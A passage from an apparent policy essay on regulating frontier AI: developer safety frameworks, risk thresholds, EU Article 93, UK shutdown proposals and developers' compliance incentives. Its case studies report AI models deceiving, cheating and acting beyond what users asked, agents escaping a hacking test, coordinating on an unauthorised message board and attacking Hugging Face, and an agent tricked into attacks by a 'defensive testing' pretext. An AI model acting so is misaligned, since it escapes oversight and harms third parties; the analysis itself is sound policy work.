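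5. If it doesn't, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

The Code requires an "appropriate" safety margin but gives no figure. The margin must account for the possibility that the model improves after the test, that the test missed some of its abilities, or that people get round the safeguards. Suppose a tier begins when a model can complete 16 of 20 laboratory planning tasks. A developer with a margin of three tasks would treat a model that completed 13 as having reached the tier. OpenAI's framework describes a similar precaution. The company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

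The duty to stop applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it, so on paper it applies before release. OpenAI's narrower framework covers models the company has released, and covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The Code never states how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow every step, get the same results for identical models and make opposite decisions about whether to proceed. A company's framework must describe whether governments influence that decision, but the company could truthfully write that they do not.

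OpenAI's framework shows how much room for judgement remains. It has three tiers each for cyber attacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. The company decides whether a model has reached a tier by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The public summary describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory and sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them. The AI Office may have seen more than this summary.

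A company can also rewrite its criteria. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, an older policy that it maintains alongside the one for regulators, after its Astra model came close to a "critical" level of hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. An incident like the Hugging Face attack is a good reason to revise a safety policy, but a company that does so while a new model is approaching one of the policy's limits could also be loosening that limit to accommodate the model. To address this, the Code requires signatories to record what they changed in their frameworks and why.

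### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it showed high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

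OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence that a developer will sometimes follow its own standards even when that hurts its business. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its conference for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but calls it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. He argues that competitors with weaker models have strong incentives to ignore similar concerns.

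Outsiders could read Jain's explanation, OpenAI's published framework, and AISI's test results for GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. On the day OpenAI shelved that model's successor, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. A reader might reasonably ask why GPT-6 Astra passed and its successor failed.

Nobody could answer that question from the published framework, because it contains no pass mark for deception. The Code would not have helped either, because a developer must give the AI Office a model report when it puts a model on the market, but not when it shelves one. OpenAI also said it would keep using the same underlying model to build future versions of GPT-6. Jackson points out that the public has to take the company's word that it will fix the problems without another escape.

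It may not matter much if outsiders can't check a company's decision to be cautious. But the company would have used the same private standards to decide that the model was safe enough, and if that decision were wrong, it could hurt people who had no say in it.

### How far a regulator can replace the developer's judgement

A regulator can fairly easily reject a bad justification. The AI Office could object that a company's risk tiers are not measurable, that its safety margin is too small for the uncertainty in its tests, or that it left out a risk. It would have a harder case against a company that carefully followed sensible criteria and still accepted more risk than officials liked. To order that company to withdraw its model, the office would need its own view of what risk is acceptable, and a court would ask it to explain the basis for that view.

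Legislators could set minimum criteria. They might forbid the sale of any model that gives novices serious help with a pathogen, unless outside testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. The state would then decide the most important question and leave the rest to the developer. The UK has not set even minimum criteria, which is why the business committee listed missing thresholds first among the ten gaps it identified.

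A regulator could judge every release itself, but it would have to understand each model about as well as the developer does. It would also share the blame for mistakes. A company with official approval might stop looking for dangers the regulator had missed, and point to the approval when something went wrong.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A *capability threshold* is an ability that triggers a response once a model has it. OpenAI's middle tier for biological weapons, for example, begins when a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. A *risk threshold* is the highest acceptable probability of a given level of harm. A government might require the yearly chance of a pandemic that starts with a model's help to stay below 1 in 100,000.

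Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to work out capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. An invented example shows how this might work. Suppose that:

- 100 people a year try to make a pathogen with a model's help
- the model gives each of them an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding
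- 1 in 100 successes leads to a pandemic

The yearly risk is 100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000. To get below 1 in 100,000, the developer would have to cut the extra chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to less than 1 in 100,000. It could then set a capability threshold at the point where tests show that a model, with its safeguards on, raises novices' chance of success by more than that.

The example also shows why Koessler and colleagues don't trust the final number. If each of the three estimates could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from one pandemic in a million years to one every year. Testers can, however, observe whether a model helps a volunteer complete a laboratory task.

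A capability threshold can obscure the judgement about risk. It doesn't measure how many people will misuse the model or how well hospitals would cope. It may also leave out how the model tends to behave. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its tendencies, and a threshold based only on its abilities might not have stopped it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers who measure only the risk a model adds choose their baselines inconsistently. Comparing each model with the previous one can hide growth in the total risk. OpenAI avoids this in its biological tier by comparing the model's help with the tools available in 2021. A regulator could require every developer to use the same fixed baseline without setting a number for acceptable risk.

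### Britain's numbers for tolerable risk

Britain has set numerical limits on the risk from other dangers. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 document from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into three groups. Some are unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. Others are so small that the regulator would not usually ask for more precautions. People may tolerate the risks in between for the sake of the benefits, as long as whoever creates them keeps them as low as reasonably practicable.

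| Risk per year | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Death of a particular worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 |
| Death of a particular member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of a particular worker or member of the public | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| An accident at one major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 |

These numbers have a political origin. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", according to HSE's document on nuclear power. The limit for accidents that kill 50 people came from a study of industrial sites on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the study, and ministers judged that the risk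 was just tolerable after improvements.

HSE calls the numbers guidelines and says the limits on individual risk rarely make a difference, because most industries keep risks well below them. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Public feeling can also matter more than the figures. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing companies that run such activities, even though deaths had been rare.

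HSE can be stricter about new risks than existing ones. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of its general limit for the public. Refusing permission for new houses is less disruptive than removing existing ones. For the same reason, an AI regulator could require more safety before a release than it would require of a model that hospitals already depend on.

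Risk estimates for frontier AI would be much less certain than those for a chemical plant. Engineers know how often valves and pumps fail, and can combine these figures to estimate the chance of an explosion. Estimates for AI have to account for criminals who look for weaknesses in the safety system, and for models that may behave differently when they recognise a test. Frontier AI also has a short history. To be 95% confident from experience alone that a model's yearly chance of causing a disaster is below 1 in 10,000, a regulator would need about 30,000 years of use without one, or 3,000 years with ten similar models in use at once.

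The Code allows developers to describe a risk in words, such as "moderate", instead of numbers. That may be honest, but "moderate" can mean almost anything. A regulator could instead ask for a numerical range and the assumptions behind it, and apply its limit to the pessimistic end of that range.

### Ten acceptable models

Even a perfectly measured limit for each model would not limit the total risk. Suppose a government accepts any model with a yearly chance of causing a disaster of no more than 1 in 10,000, and ten models exactly meet this limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is:

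1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰ ≈ 1/1,000

After ten years, the total risk would be about 1 in 100. It would be smaller if the models shared weaknesses and several failed in the same circumstances, but the government could hardly rely on that.

Each of the ten models would be within HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for accidents that kill 50 people, but together they would be at five times the limit. HSE assesses a company's chemical units in one location as a single activity, so the company can't get around the limit by dividing up a dangerous site. The Code requires developers to consider a model's overall risk, which combines the different risks of that model but doesn't include the risks of other models on the market.

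If the government wanted to keep the total at 1 in 10,000, each of the ten models could have a risk of only about 1 in 100,000. An eleventh developer would need a share of the total, so the government would have to tighten the limit for everyone or turn the newcomer away. Replacing an old model with a new one need not increase the total, but open-weight models stay in use for as long as people keep copies. The AI Office could at least estimate the total for the developers that send it reports. No company can do this, because none sees its competitors' risk assessments.

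### One model, two national limits

Suppose a model has a 1 in 30,000 chance each year of helping to start a pandemic. Country A accepts a yearly risk of up to 1 in 10,000, while Country B accepts only up to 1 in 100,000. B has a tenth of the model's users, and the risk is proportional to use. A pandemic would reach both countries wherever it started.

| What happens | Yearly risk to people in both countries | Who gets the benefits |
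|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the model everywhere | 1 in 30,000 | Both countries |
| B keeps the model out | About 1 in 33,000 | Only A |
| The developer improves the model everywhere to meet B's limit | 1 in 100,000 | Both countries, perhaps later |

If B keeps the model out, it removes only a tenth of the risk. Its people lose the model's benefits and still face three times the risk that B considers acceptable. A safer version just for B would let its people use the model but leave almost the same risk. B gets the protection it wants only if the developer changes the model for everyone, which means B in effect sets the limit for A.

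For harm that stays where people use the model, such as bad medical advice, each country can have its own limit.

### Whose tolerance should count

HSE acknowledges that "what is unacceptable in one society may be tolerable in another". A poor country with few doctors may have more to gain from an AI system that gives medical advice, but also more to fear from an outbreak. Its people might accept or refuse different risks than the French or Americans would, and it would be hard to call their choices mistaken.

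A country with a strict limit on risk has reason to be careful about imposing it on the rest of the world. If the EU made a developer delay a model by a year, patients elsewhere, who did not elect the European Parliament, might wait a year longer for a new medicine. But the stricter country can reply that a more permissive one also imposes its choice on others, because a pandemic that a model helped cause would threaten people who had never used the model. The stricter country's claim is strong when it asks for safeguards against a danger that crosses borders, and much weaker when it wants to decide what advice a model may give to people in another country.

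The home state has a similar problem when it allows a release. HSE's limit for the public applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". That reasoning assumes the people in danger belong to the society that benefits. When the US government accepts a risk from an American model, people in Kenya may share the danger and some of the benefits, but most of the profits and tax revenue go to the United States, and Kenyans can't vote there. US approval therefore gives Kenya no reason to accept the risk, even if it is enough for Americans.

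A strict home state is less of a threat to foreigners, because holding back a dangerous model protects them too. They may still object if they need the model to defend their own computers, or if the home state reserves it for its own agencies.

Countries would do better to agree on a common limit for dangers that cross borders. OpenAI has called for compatible international approaches to managing risk and to deciding when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, offers a starting point for shared safety standards. Companies have an interest in meeting one standard instead of forty, but that isn't a reason to reject the idea. Governments would still have to divide up the risk. If they agreed on a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the United States and China would probably each want most of it for their own developers, and countries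 with no frontier developer might want a lower total.

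## Whether harm can be prevented from where the system is used

Even if governments agreed on a limit, someone would have to enforce it before a model did any harm. A fine comes too late, and a developer abroad may never pay it. To prevent harm, a host state needs the power to stop or change a model, and what it can do depends on the model's stage of development or release. The UK, for example, has little control over a training run in Texas but a good deal over an app sold in Leeds.

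### Five points at which a state can act

The table shows how prevention powers usually work, from the earliest to the latest. Actual laws vary.

| Power | Who must obey | What proof it needs | How fast it works | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before training | The developer, and perhaps its data centre | The developer shows that its plan is safe, before there is a model to test | Training waits for the decision | Against a refusal, while training waits |
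| Approval before release | The developer or a local seller | The developer shows that the finished model is safe enough | The launch waits, perhaps for months | Against a refusal, while the model stays off the market |
| Conditions on release | The developer and companies that supply the model | The regulator identifies a weakness that the condition would fix | Days or weeks, if the developer can make the change | Against the condition, often while the model is on sale |
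| Emergency suspension | The developer, app stores, cloud companies or internet providers | Reasonable grounds to fear serious harm soon | Hours or days | Usually after the suspension has begun |
| Withdrawal or recall | The developer and anyone still supplying the model | Evidence that will survive a court case | Weeks or months | Against the order, which may stay in force meanwhile |

If a law requires approval, a model stays off the market while the regulator decides, but if the regulator has to order a suspension or withdrawal, the model stays on sale in the meantime. This matters a lot to a host state because the evidence is abroad and takes time to get. A developer that needs approval also has a strong incentive to send the evidence quickly.

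Approval can be slow. The European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess a new medicine, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. A frontier developer may replace its model in that time.

Requiring approval before training, as ControlAI's proposed licence would, is mostly a power of the home state. A host state could more realistically require approval before release. Baroness Kidron proposed this for the UK in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). AISI would have to assess and approve certain AI products before anyone made them available in the UK. Suppliers would have to demonstrate that the products were "not capable" of crossing seven red lines, including evading human oversight, helping with biological weapons and speeding up sophisticated attacks on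 critical infrastructure.

That test is very demanding, because no number of trials can prove that a model lacks an ability, and some models already on sale would probably fail the test for the red line on cyber attacks. The clause also sets no deadline for AISI's decision and provides no appeal. A workable version would add both and set a standard of proof that a good developer could meet.

### Article 93, step by step

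The EU's power to stop a model is in Article 93 of the AI Act. If informal talks with a developer fail, a case could go as follows:

1. The AI Office collects documents and may evaluate the model under Article 92. If the Commission wants the developer to add safeguards against a systemic risk, this evaluation must first have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level.
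2. The office may open a *structured dialogue* with the developer about what should change. It can skip this step.
3. During the dialogue, the developer of a systemic-risk model can offer *commitments*, such as limiting a dangerous feature to vetted customers. The Commission can make these legally binding and close the case.
4. Otherwise, the Commission can require the developer to meet its documentation duties, to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
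5. The Commission must give its reasons. It must normally allow the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but in an urgent case it can act first and hear the developer afterwards.
6. A developer that ignores the measure risks a fine. It can ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure, usually within about two months. The measure stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it.

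Developers can be fined for refusing measures "requested" under Article 93. To *restrict* a model might mean selling it only to certain customers. To *withdraw* it means to stop supplying it, and to *recall* it means to take it out of use where customers already have it. For a model that runs only on the developer's computers, withdrawal and recall have much the same effect, because the developer can switch the model off.

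The article sets a standard of evidence for requiring new safeguards but not for withdrawal, which only has to meet the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the Commission would still need strong evidence, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and a developer facing withdrawal would almost certainly sue.

A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, and it can send the AI Office its model report on the day of the launch. It must notify the Commission during training, so officials have a chance to warn it earlier, and a warning could persuade it to wait. But it is doubtful whether the Commission could use Article 93 against a model that isn't yet on the EU market.

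The procedure is also slow unless the case is urgent. More than three months after the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, it had not publicly ordered any developer to change or withdraw a model.

### Blocking ChatGPT, DeepSeek and foreign services in China

Governments have blocked foreign AI services, mostly for reasons other than safety. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on so much personal information and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had no office in the EU, but it blocked Italian users within about two days.

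In April, the Garante published conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI explained more clearly how it used personal data, gave Europeans a way to object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT became available in Italy again on 28 April, after four weeks.

The order put effective pressure on the company but was less effective at blocking access to ChatGPT. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that it led to a significant increase in the use of tools for getting round internet blocks. They also found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Some of the programmers had probably regained access to ChatGPT by then.

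DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was less cooperative. When the Garante asked in January 2025 how DeepSeek used Italians' data, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores on 29 January, and the next day the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, at least at first.

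DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, so anyone with enough computing power could run a copy. The copies hardly mattered to the Garante, since a copy on an Italian server sends no personal data to China. If the Garante had been trying to keep a dangerous ability out of Italy, they would have defeated the ban.

China has the most thorough system for blocking foreign AI services. Under rules in force since August 2023, its internet regulator can have other bodies take "technical measures" against generative AI services from abroad that break Chinese law. China can use the national filtering system that already blocks many foreign websites. Most people in China cannot reach ChatGPT without special software, although some use such software.

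China blocks ChatGPT with a national internet filter, but OpenAI also does not offer it there. In July 2024 the company began to cut off Chinese software developers who were connecting to its models. China can also do without American chatbots because it has good ones of its own. Britain has no national filter and no frontier developer of its own, and building a filter would give the government far more control over the internet than AI safety could justify.

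In each country, the result depended heavily on how companies responded. OpenAI chose to comply in Italy, and the app stores stopped offering DeepSeek to new users. A ban is therefore likely to work best against a company that wants to return to the market.

### The shutdown power that British peers proposed

In August 2026, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed letting ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Their version, published in the UK Parliament list, goes further than Sobel's Commons amendment because it would also cover AI systems running outside data centres, if they were available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to operators of essential services.

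The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something has compromised the security or operation of important computer systems.
- An AI system caused or contributed to the problem.
- The problem could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

Companies would have to prepare for a shutdown by installing the necessary equipment, keeping a secure line to the minister open and holding regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report what went wrong and take steps to prevent a repeat before starting again. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days.

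The draft also has some odd gaps. It makes failing to prepare a crime, with up to two years in prison, but does not expressly make it a crime to ignore the shutdown order. If officials close premises or switch off systems because they suspect a company has failed to prepare, the company can ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. Ministers could use the shutdown power only if there was a problem with computer systems, so a chatbot helping someone make a pathogen would not be enough on its own.

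*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it reached critical infrastructure. This overstates what the text would do, since the minister could act only after something had already compromised important systems. The power could still stop the damage from spreading, which is a good reason to have it.

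On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. A week later, the Cabinet Office rejected a proposed shutdown power, saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026), which quotes a BBC report, explains that people could still develop and misuse the models elsewhere.

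The government's argument is correct about models running abroad, but it doesn't answer the case for a power over those running in Britain. If an AI agent in a data centre near London were attacking the electricity grid, ministers would want to be able to switch it off, whatever was happening abroad. In October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that officials were now working out how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and that the state must be able to "contain the risks". He did not say what legal power they would use.

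### Harm that starts in another country

Most attacks over the internet don't depend on whether the victim's country allows the model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a case that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group got Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

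Anthropic did not offer its models in China, so the attackers had already evaded one restriction. If every country with a target had also banned the model, the attack could still have gone ahead. Anthropic was in a much better position than those countries to notice the attack and cut off the accounts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the BBC that switching off access in an emergency "will do little to protect you" from superintelligent systems built in the United States, according to Slashdot. If he is right about what those systems could do, a British ban would do almost nothing about the worst risk, though Britain could still have reason to address smaller ones.

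### Harm before release: the attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test of their hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced some of their safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the agents obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems.

METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

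Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying the models had "gone rogue". They argue that OpenAI had told the models to find complex ways through a computer system and had not reliably enforced any limits, so the fault lay with the people who set up the test. METR's findings partly support this, since the agents were pursuing a better result in the test they had been given. But hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on another company went far beyond what OpenAI had asked for. Better isolation would help whichever description is right.

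Would any host state have been able to prevent the attack? Imagine that the agents had broken into a company in Manchester instead:

- *Approval before training* might have helped if the licence had required a plan for containing tests. But British inspectors could not have entered OpenAI's premises to see whether it followed the plan.
- *Approval before release* and *conditions on release* would normally cover the version that OpenAI offered to customers. They would not have covered a private test with weaker safeguards.
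- *Emergency suspension* requires officials to know about the emergency. Even if someone had told them, the models were running on OpenAI's computers, beyond the reach of a British order.
- *Withdrawal or recall* would have taken a product away from British customers, who had nothing to do with the attack.

The most promising option is to make market access depend on the company's conduct as a whole. OpenAI, for example, could sell nothing in a country until it showed that it could contain its tests. The EU's AI Act comes closest to this, but the Commission could not yet enforce it when the attack happened. Ansari cites legal research that concludes the Act covers AI systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in enough detail how its duties would apply to such systems.

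Even a clear duty would have worked only by making OpenAI more careful in advance, because officials in Brussels could not have watched the test. Technology might eventually let them check more from a distance. Narayan said the government would explore how British expertise in hardware could help outsiders verify developers' claims about how they build and run their models. If a chip could prove which jobs it had run, for instance, a foreign regulator might be able to check whether a company had followed the testing rules. For now, the home state is the only government that can inspect the test environment and stop a test that looks unsafe.

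The company in Manchester could also have protected itself by limiting what each login could open and keeping its most important systems separate, although it couldn't have repaired a flaw that nobody knew about. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can contain harm this way without owning a frontier model.

### Models that nobody can recall

Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July 2026, 11 days after it launched the model. A foreign regulator had only those 11 days to act, because a recall would be impossible once the weights were public. The EU normally gives a developer at least ten working days, or two weeks, to respond before it orders a withdrawal. To act before the weights were published, the Commission would have had to treat the case as urgent, find strong evidence within days and persuade a company in Beijing to obey.

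Once a developer has published a model's weights, a state can order websites to remove them and forbid local companies to offer the model, but it can't find every copy. China, Moonshot's home state, could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 with a single order to the company. For open-weight models, the power to approve a release beforehand is therefore much more useful than any later power, and the developer's own government can usually exercise it best.

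A host state still has some control over the largest models, because they are hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each. Holding them in memory requires 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Few people have that at home, so most users in Britain would depend on a cloud company that the regulator could find. This control may not last, since Ansari notes that developers can now fit abilities that once needed a data centre into models small enough for ordinary computers.

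Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, check or restrict models while people use them. Companies already sell the underlying technology for 15 of them. But he found that these tools work only when the organisation running the model cooperates and its users are not highly skilled. An outside platform's controls may still work after someone has removed a model's own safeguards. None of the tools was adequate against a capable government running its own copy of a model.

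### What partial prevention is worth

Ritchie's point that a country can still keep local harms out is a good answer to the Cabinet Office, but it is stronger for some harms than for others.

| Harm | How much a British ban would prevent | What British defenders would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot has sexual conversations with a child in Britain | Most of it | Nothing |
| A pupil uses an AI tool to make fake nude pictures of a classmate | Much of it, unless the pupil uses a VPN or a local copy | Nothing |
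| A British clinic follows an AI system's bad advice | Nearly all of it, if staff obey the ban | No defence, though patients also lose the good advice |
| Fraudsters abroad use a model to imitate a victim's relative | Very little | Perhaps some help in detecting fakes |
| Criminals abroad use a model to hack a British hospital | Very little | Help in finding and fixing flaws |
| Someone abroad uses a model to make a pathogen | Almost nothing | Perhaps help in developing a vaccine |

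A ban protects people from the harms at the top of the table without weakening the country's defences. Some teenagers will get round it, as some Italians did in 2023, but a ban that stops most of them still does a lot of good. A ban offers little protection against the harms at the bottom and may leave the country less able to defend itself.

A ban would also stop some people inside Britain from using a model to attack others. It would help against an impulsive amateur who would give up if the obvious tool were unavailable, but a determined group could get around the ban with a VPN or a foreign accomplice.

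Defenders against cyber attacks could lose the most from a ban on the best models. The British government's pilots found flaws in its own systems, and Smith reports that researchers used OpenAI's tools to help find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Attackers can use such tools too, and cheaply. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate from March that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65. If a country banned the best models, its hospitals would have weaker tools to defend themselves against these attackers.

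However, organisations also have to fix the flaws, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI may already be finding them faster than they can be fixed. They also observe that the AI-assisted attacks seen so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software. A hospital that still has those weaknesses would gain more from fixing them than from getting the latest model a month earlier.

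The defensive argument is weaker for biological weapons because, as Ritchie points out, an attacker whose virus fails can try again. But even a small chance that a model would speed up vaccine development is a reason to let a few trusted laboratories use the model.

A government could bar a model with dangerous hacking abilities from general sale but let vetted security teams use it, much as Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. Large organisations would keep most of the defensive benefit, though a small clinic's IT contractor might not qualify. The developer would also have to vet British customers and run a restricted service for a country that has just barred its main product from general sale.

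## Whether a developer will comply, delay or leave

A developer abroad doesn't have to accept a host state's terms. It can comply, launch its model there late, or stop selling there. The state has leverage if complying is the company's best option, which depends mainly on:

- how much the developer earns in that market, or hopes to earn
- what the rules cost it beyond what it already does for other countries
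- how easily it can treat that country differently from the rest
- whether customers there have good substitutes
- whether other states make the same demand

The availability of substitutes affects who loses more from a dispute. If British hospitals can switch to a rival's model within a week, a developer that leaves Britain may lose them as customers permanently. If no other model is as good, the hospitals will soon ask ministers to give way to the developer.

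### When one market's rules spread

Bradford's Brussels effect, by which EU rules spread around the world, depends on several conditions. The market must be large, and its regulator must be able and willing to enforce strict rules. The rules must target something that cannot move abroad, such as sales to European consumers. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for Europe.

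Apple's response to two EU laws shows how much the last condition matters. One law required new phones to charge through a USB-C port, and in 2023 Apple switched to that port on new iPhones worldwide instead of making two kinds of phone. The other, the Digital Markets Act, required Apple to allow rival app stores. In March 2024 Apple allowed them only in the EU, because it could easily give European customers different software.

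Frontier AI rules include both kinds of requirement. Rules on training resemble the one on charging ports, because developers rarely train a separate model for one market. But launch dates can differ by country. A developer could launch in the United States first and finish the EU's evaluations later. Americans would then use the model for months before anyone had done the extra tests.

### The choice at 20% and at 3% of revenue

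Suppose an American developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and makes a 25% profit on its sales in each country. A host state's safety rules would cost it €200 million a year. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, as in the EU, which comes to €600 million. Suppose also that the developer would have a 5% chance of paying this fine each year if it tried to comply, because it might disagree with the regulator about a risk, and a 50% chance if it ignored the rules.

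| | Market with 20% of revenue | Market with 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €4 billion | €600 million |
| Profit before compliance costs and fines | €1 billion | €150 million |
| Expected result if it complies (minus €200 million and €30 million) | €770 million profit | €80 million loss |
| Expected result if it ignores the rules (minus €300 million) | €700 million profit | €150 million loss |
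| Result if it leaves | €0 | €0 |

The developer should comply in the larger market and leave the smaller one. Complying is more profitable than leaving when the market's profit exceeds €230 million, which corresponds to revenue of €920 million, or 4.6% of the company's turnover.

Even in the larger market, however, the developer would earn more by ignoring the rules if the chance of a fine fell below about 38%. In the smaller market, if the state could collect only €60 million of any fine, the developer could stay, ignore the rules and still expect a profit of €120 million, unless the state could stop its sales.

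The smaller country could give the developer a reason to stay by copying the EU's rules. If the developer already complied in the EU, meeting the same rules again might cost only €10 million. The developer could then expect a profit of €110 million from complying.

Delaying a release often costs a developer less than leaving the market. A three-month wait would cost the developer up to €250 million in profit in the larger market but only up to €37.5 million in the smaller one. Both losses would be lower if customers kept paying for an older model. A company with a limited number of lawyers and engineers will therefore tend to deal with small markets last.

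A company can also withdraw only part of its service. After Canada passed a law requiring large platforms to pay news publishers, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there in August 2023 but kept the rest of its business. Google instead agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year. An AI developer could withhold its best model from a country and keep selling the others there.

### What a study of 375 releases found

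The best evidence of what developers have done comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI's researchers collected 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and used public sources to judge why the companies had held some of them back.

Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). These add up to about 67, so the study's 68 cases probably count a model twice if a company held it back in both places. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

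The delays rarely affected the best model. GovAI checked which model ranked highest on an index of capabilities at each point in time, and found that Britain never had to wait for it. The EU waited once, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though European software developers could connect to the model as soon as Americans could.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law and how it applies to training on personal data. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power. Features that handle images, sound or live video seemed to face more obstacles than text features. For example, OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

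The AI Act is among the laws companies most often blame for late launches, according to Euronews (2026). GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any release. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only ten months of the eight years GovAI studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The study therefore can't show how developers respond to enforceable rules on safe development.

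All four companies in the study are American, so the results may not apply to Chinese developers. The companies' public explanations may also leave out commercial reasons for a delay. And because the study uses the US launch as its baseline, it would miss a model that a developer delayed everywhere to satisfy a European rule.

The British figure shows that delays can happen without a frontier AI law. The UK had no such law, but data protection law, which is broadly similar in the UK and the EU, still caused delays. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. A new AI regulator could avoid some delays by explaining its rules early.

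GovAI found no publicly released model that a company delayed or withheld from the UK or the EU in the first five months of 2026. Smith's claim that regulation is "already delaying British access to frontier models", which cites the 7% figure, is therefore misleading about recent practice. Britain could still lose access if it passed a testing law, as Reynolds fears, but GovAI's study provides little evidence that it would. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

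### Nineteen days without Fable 5

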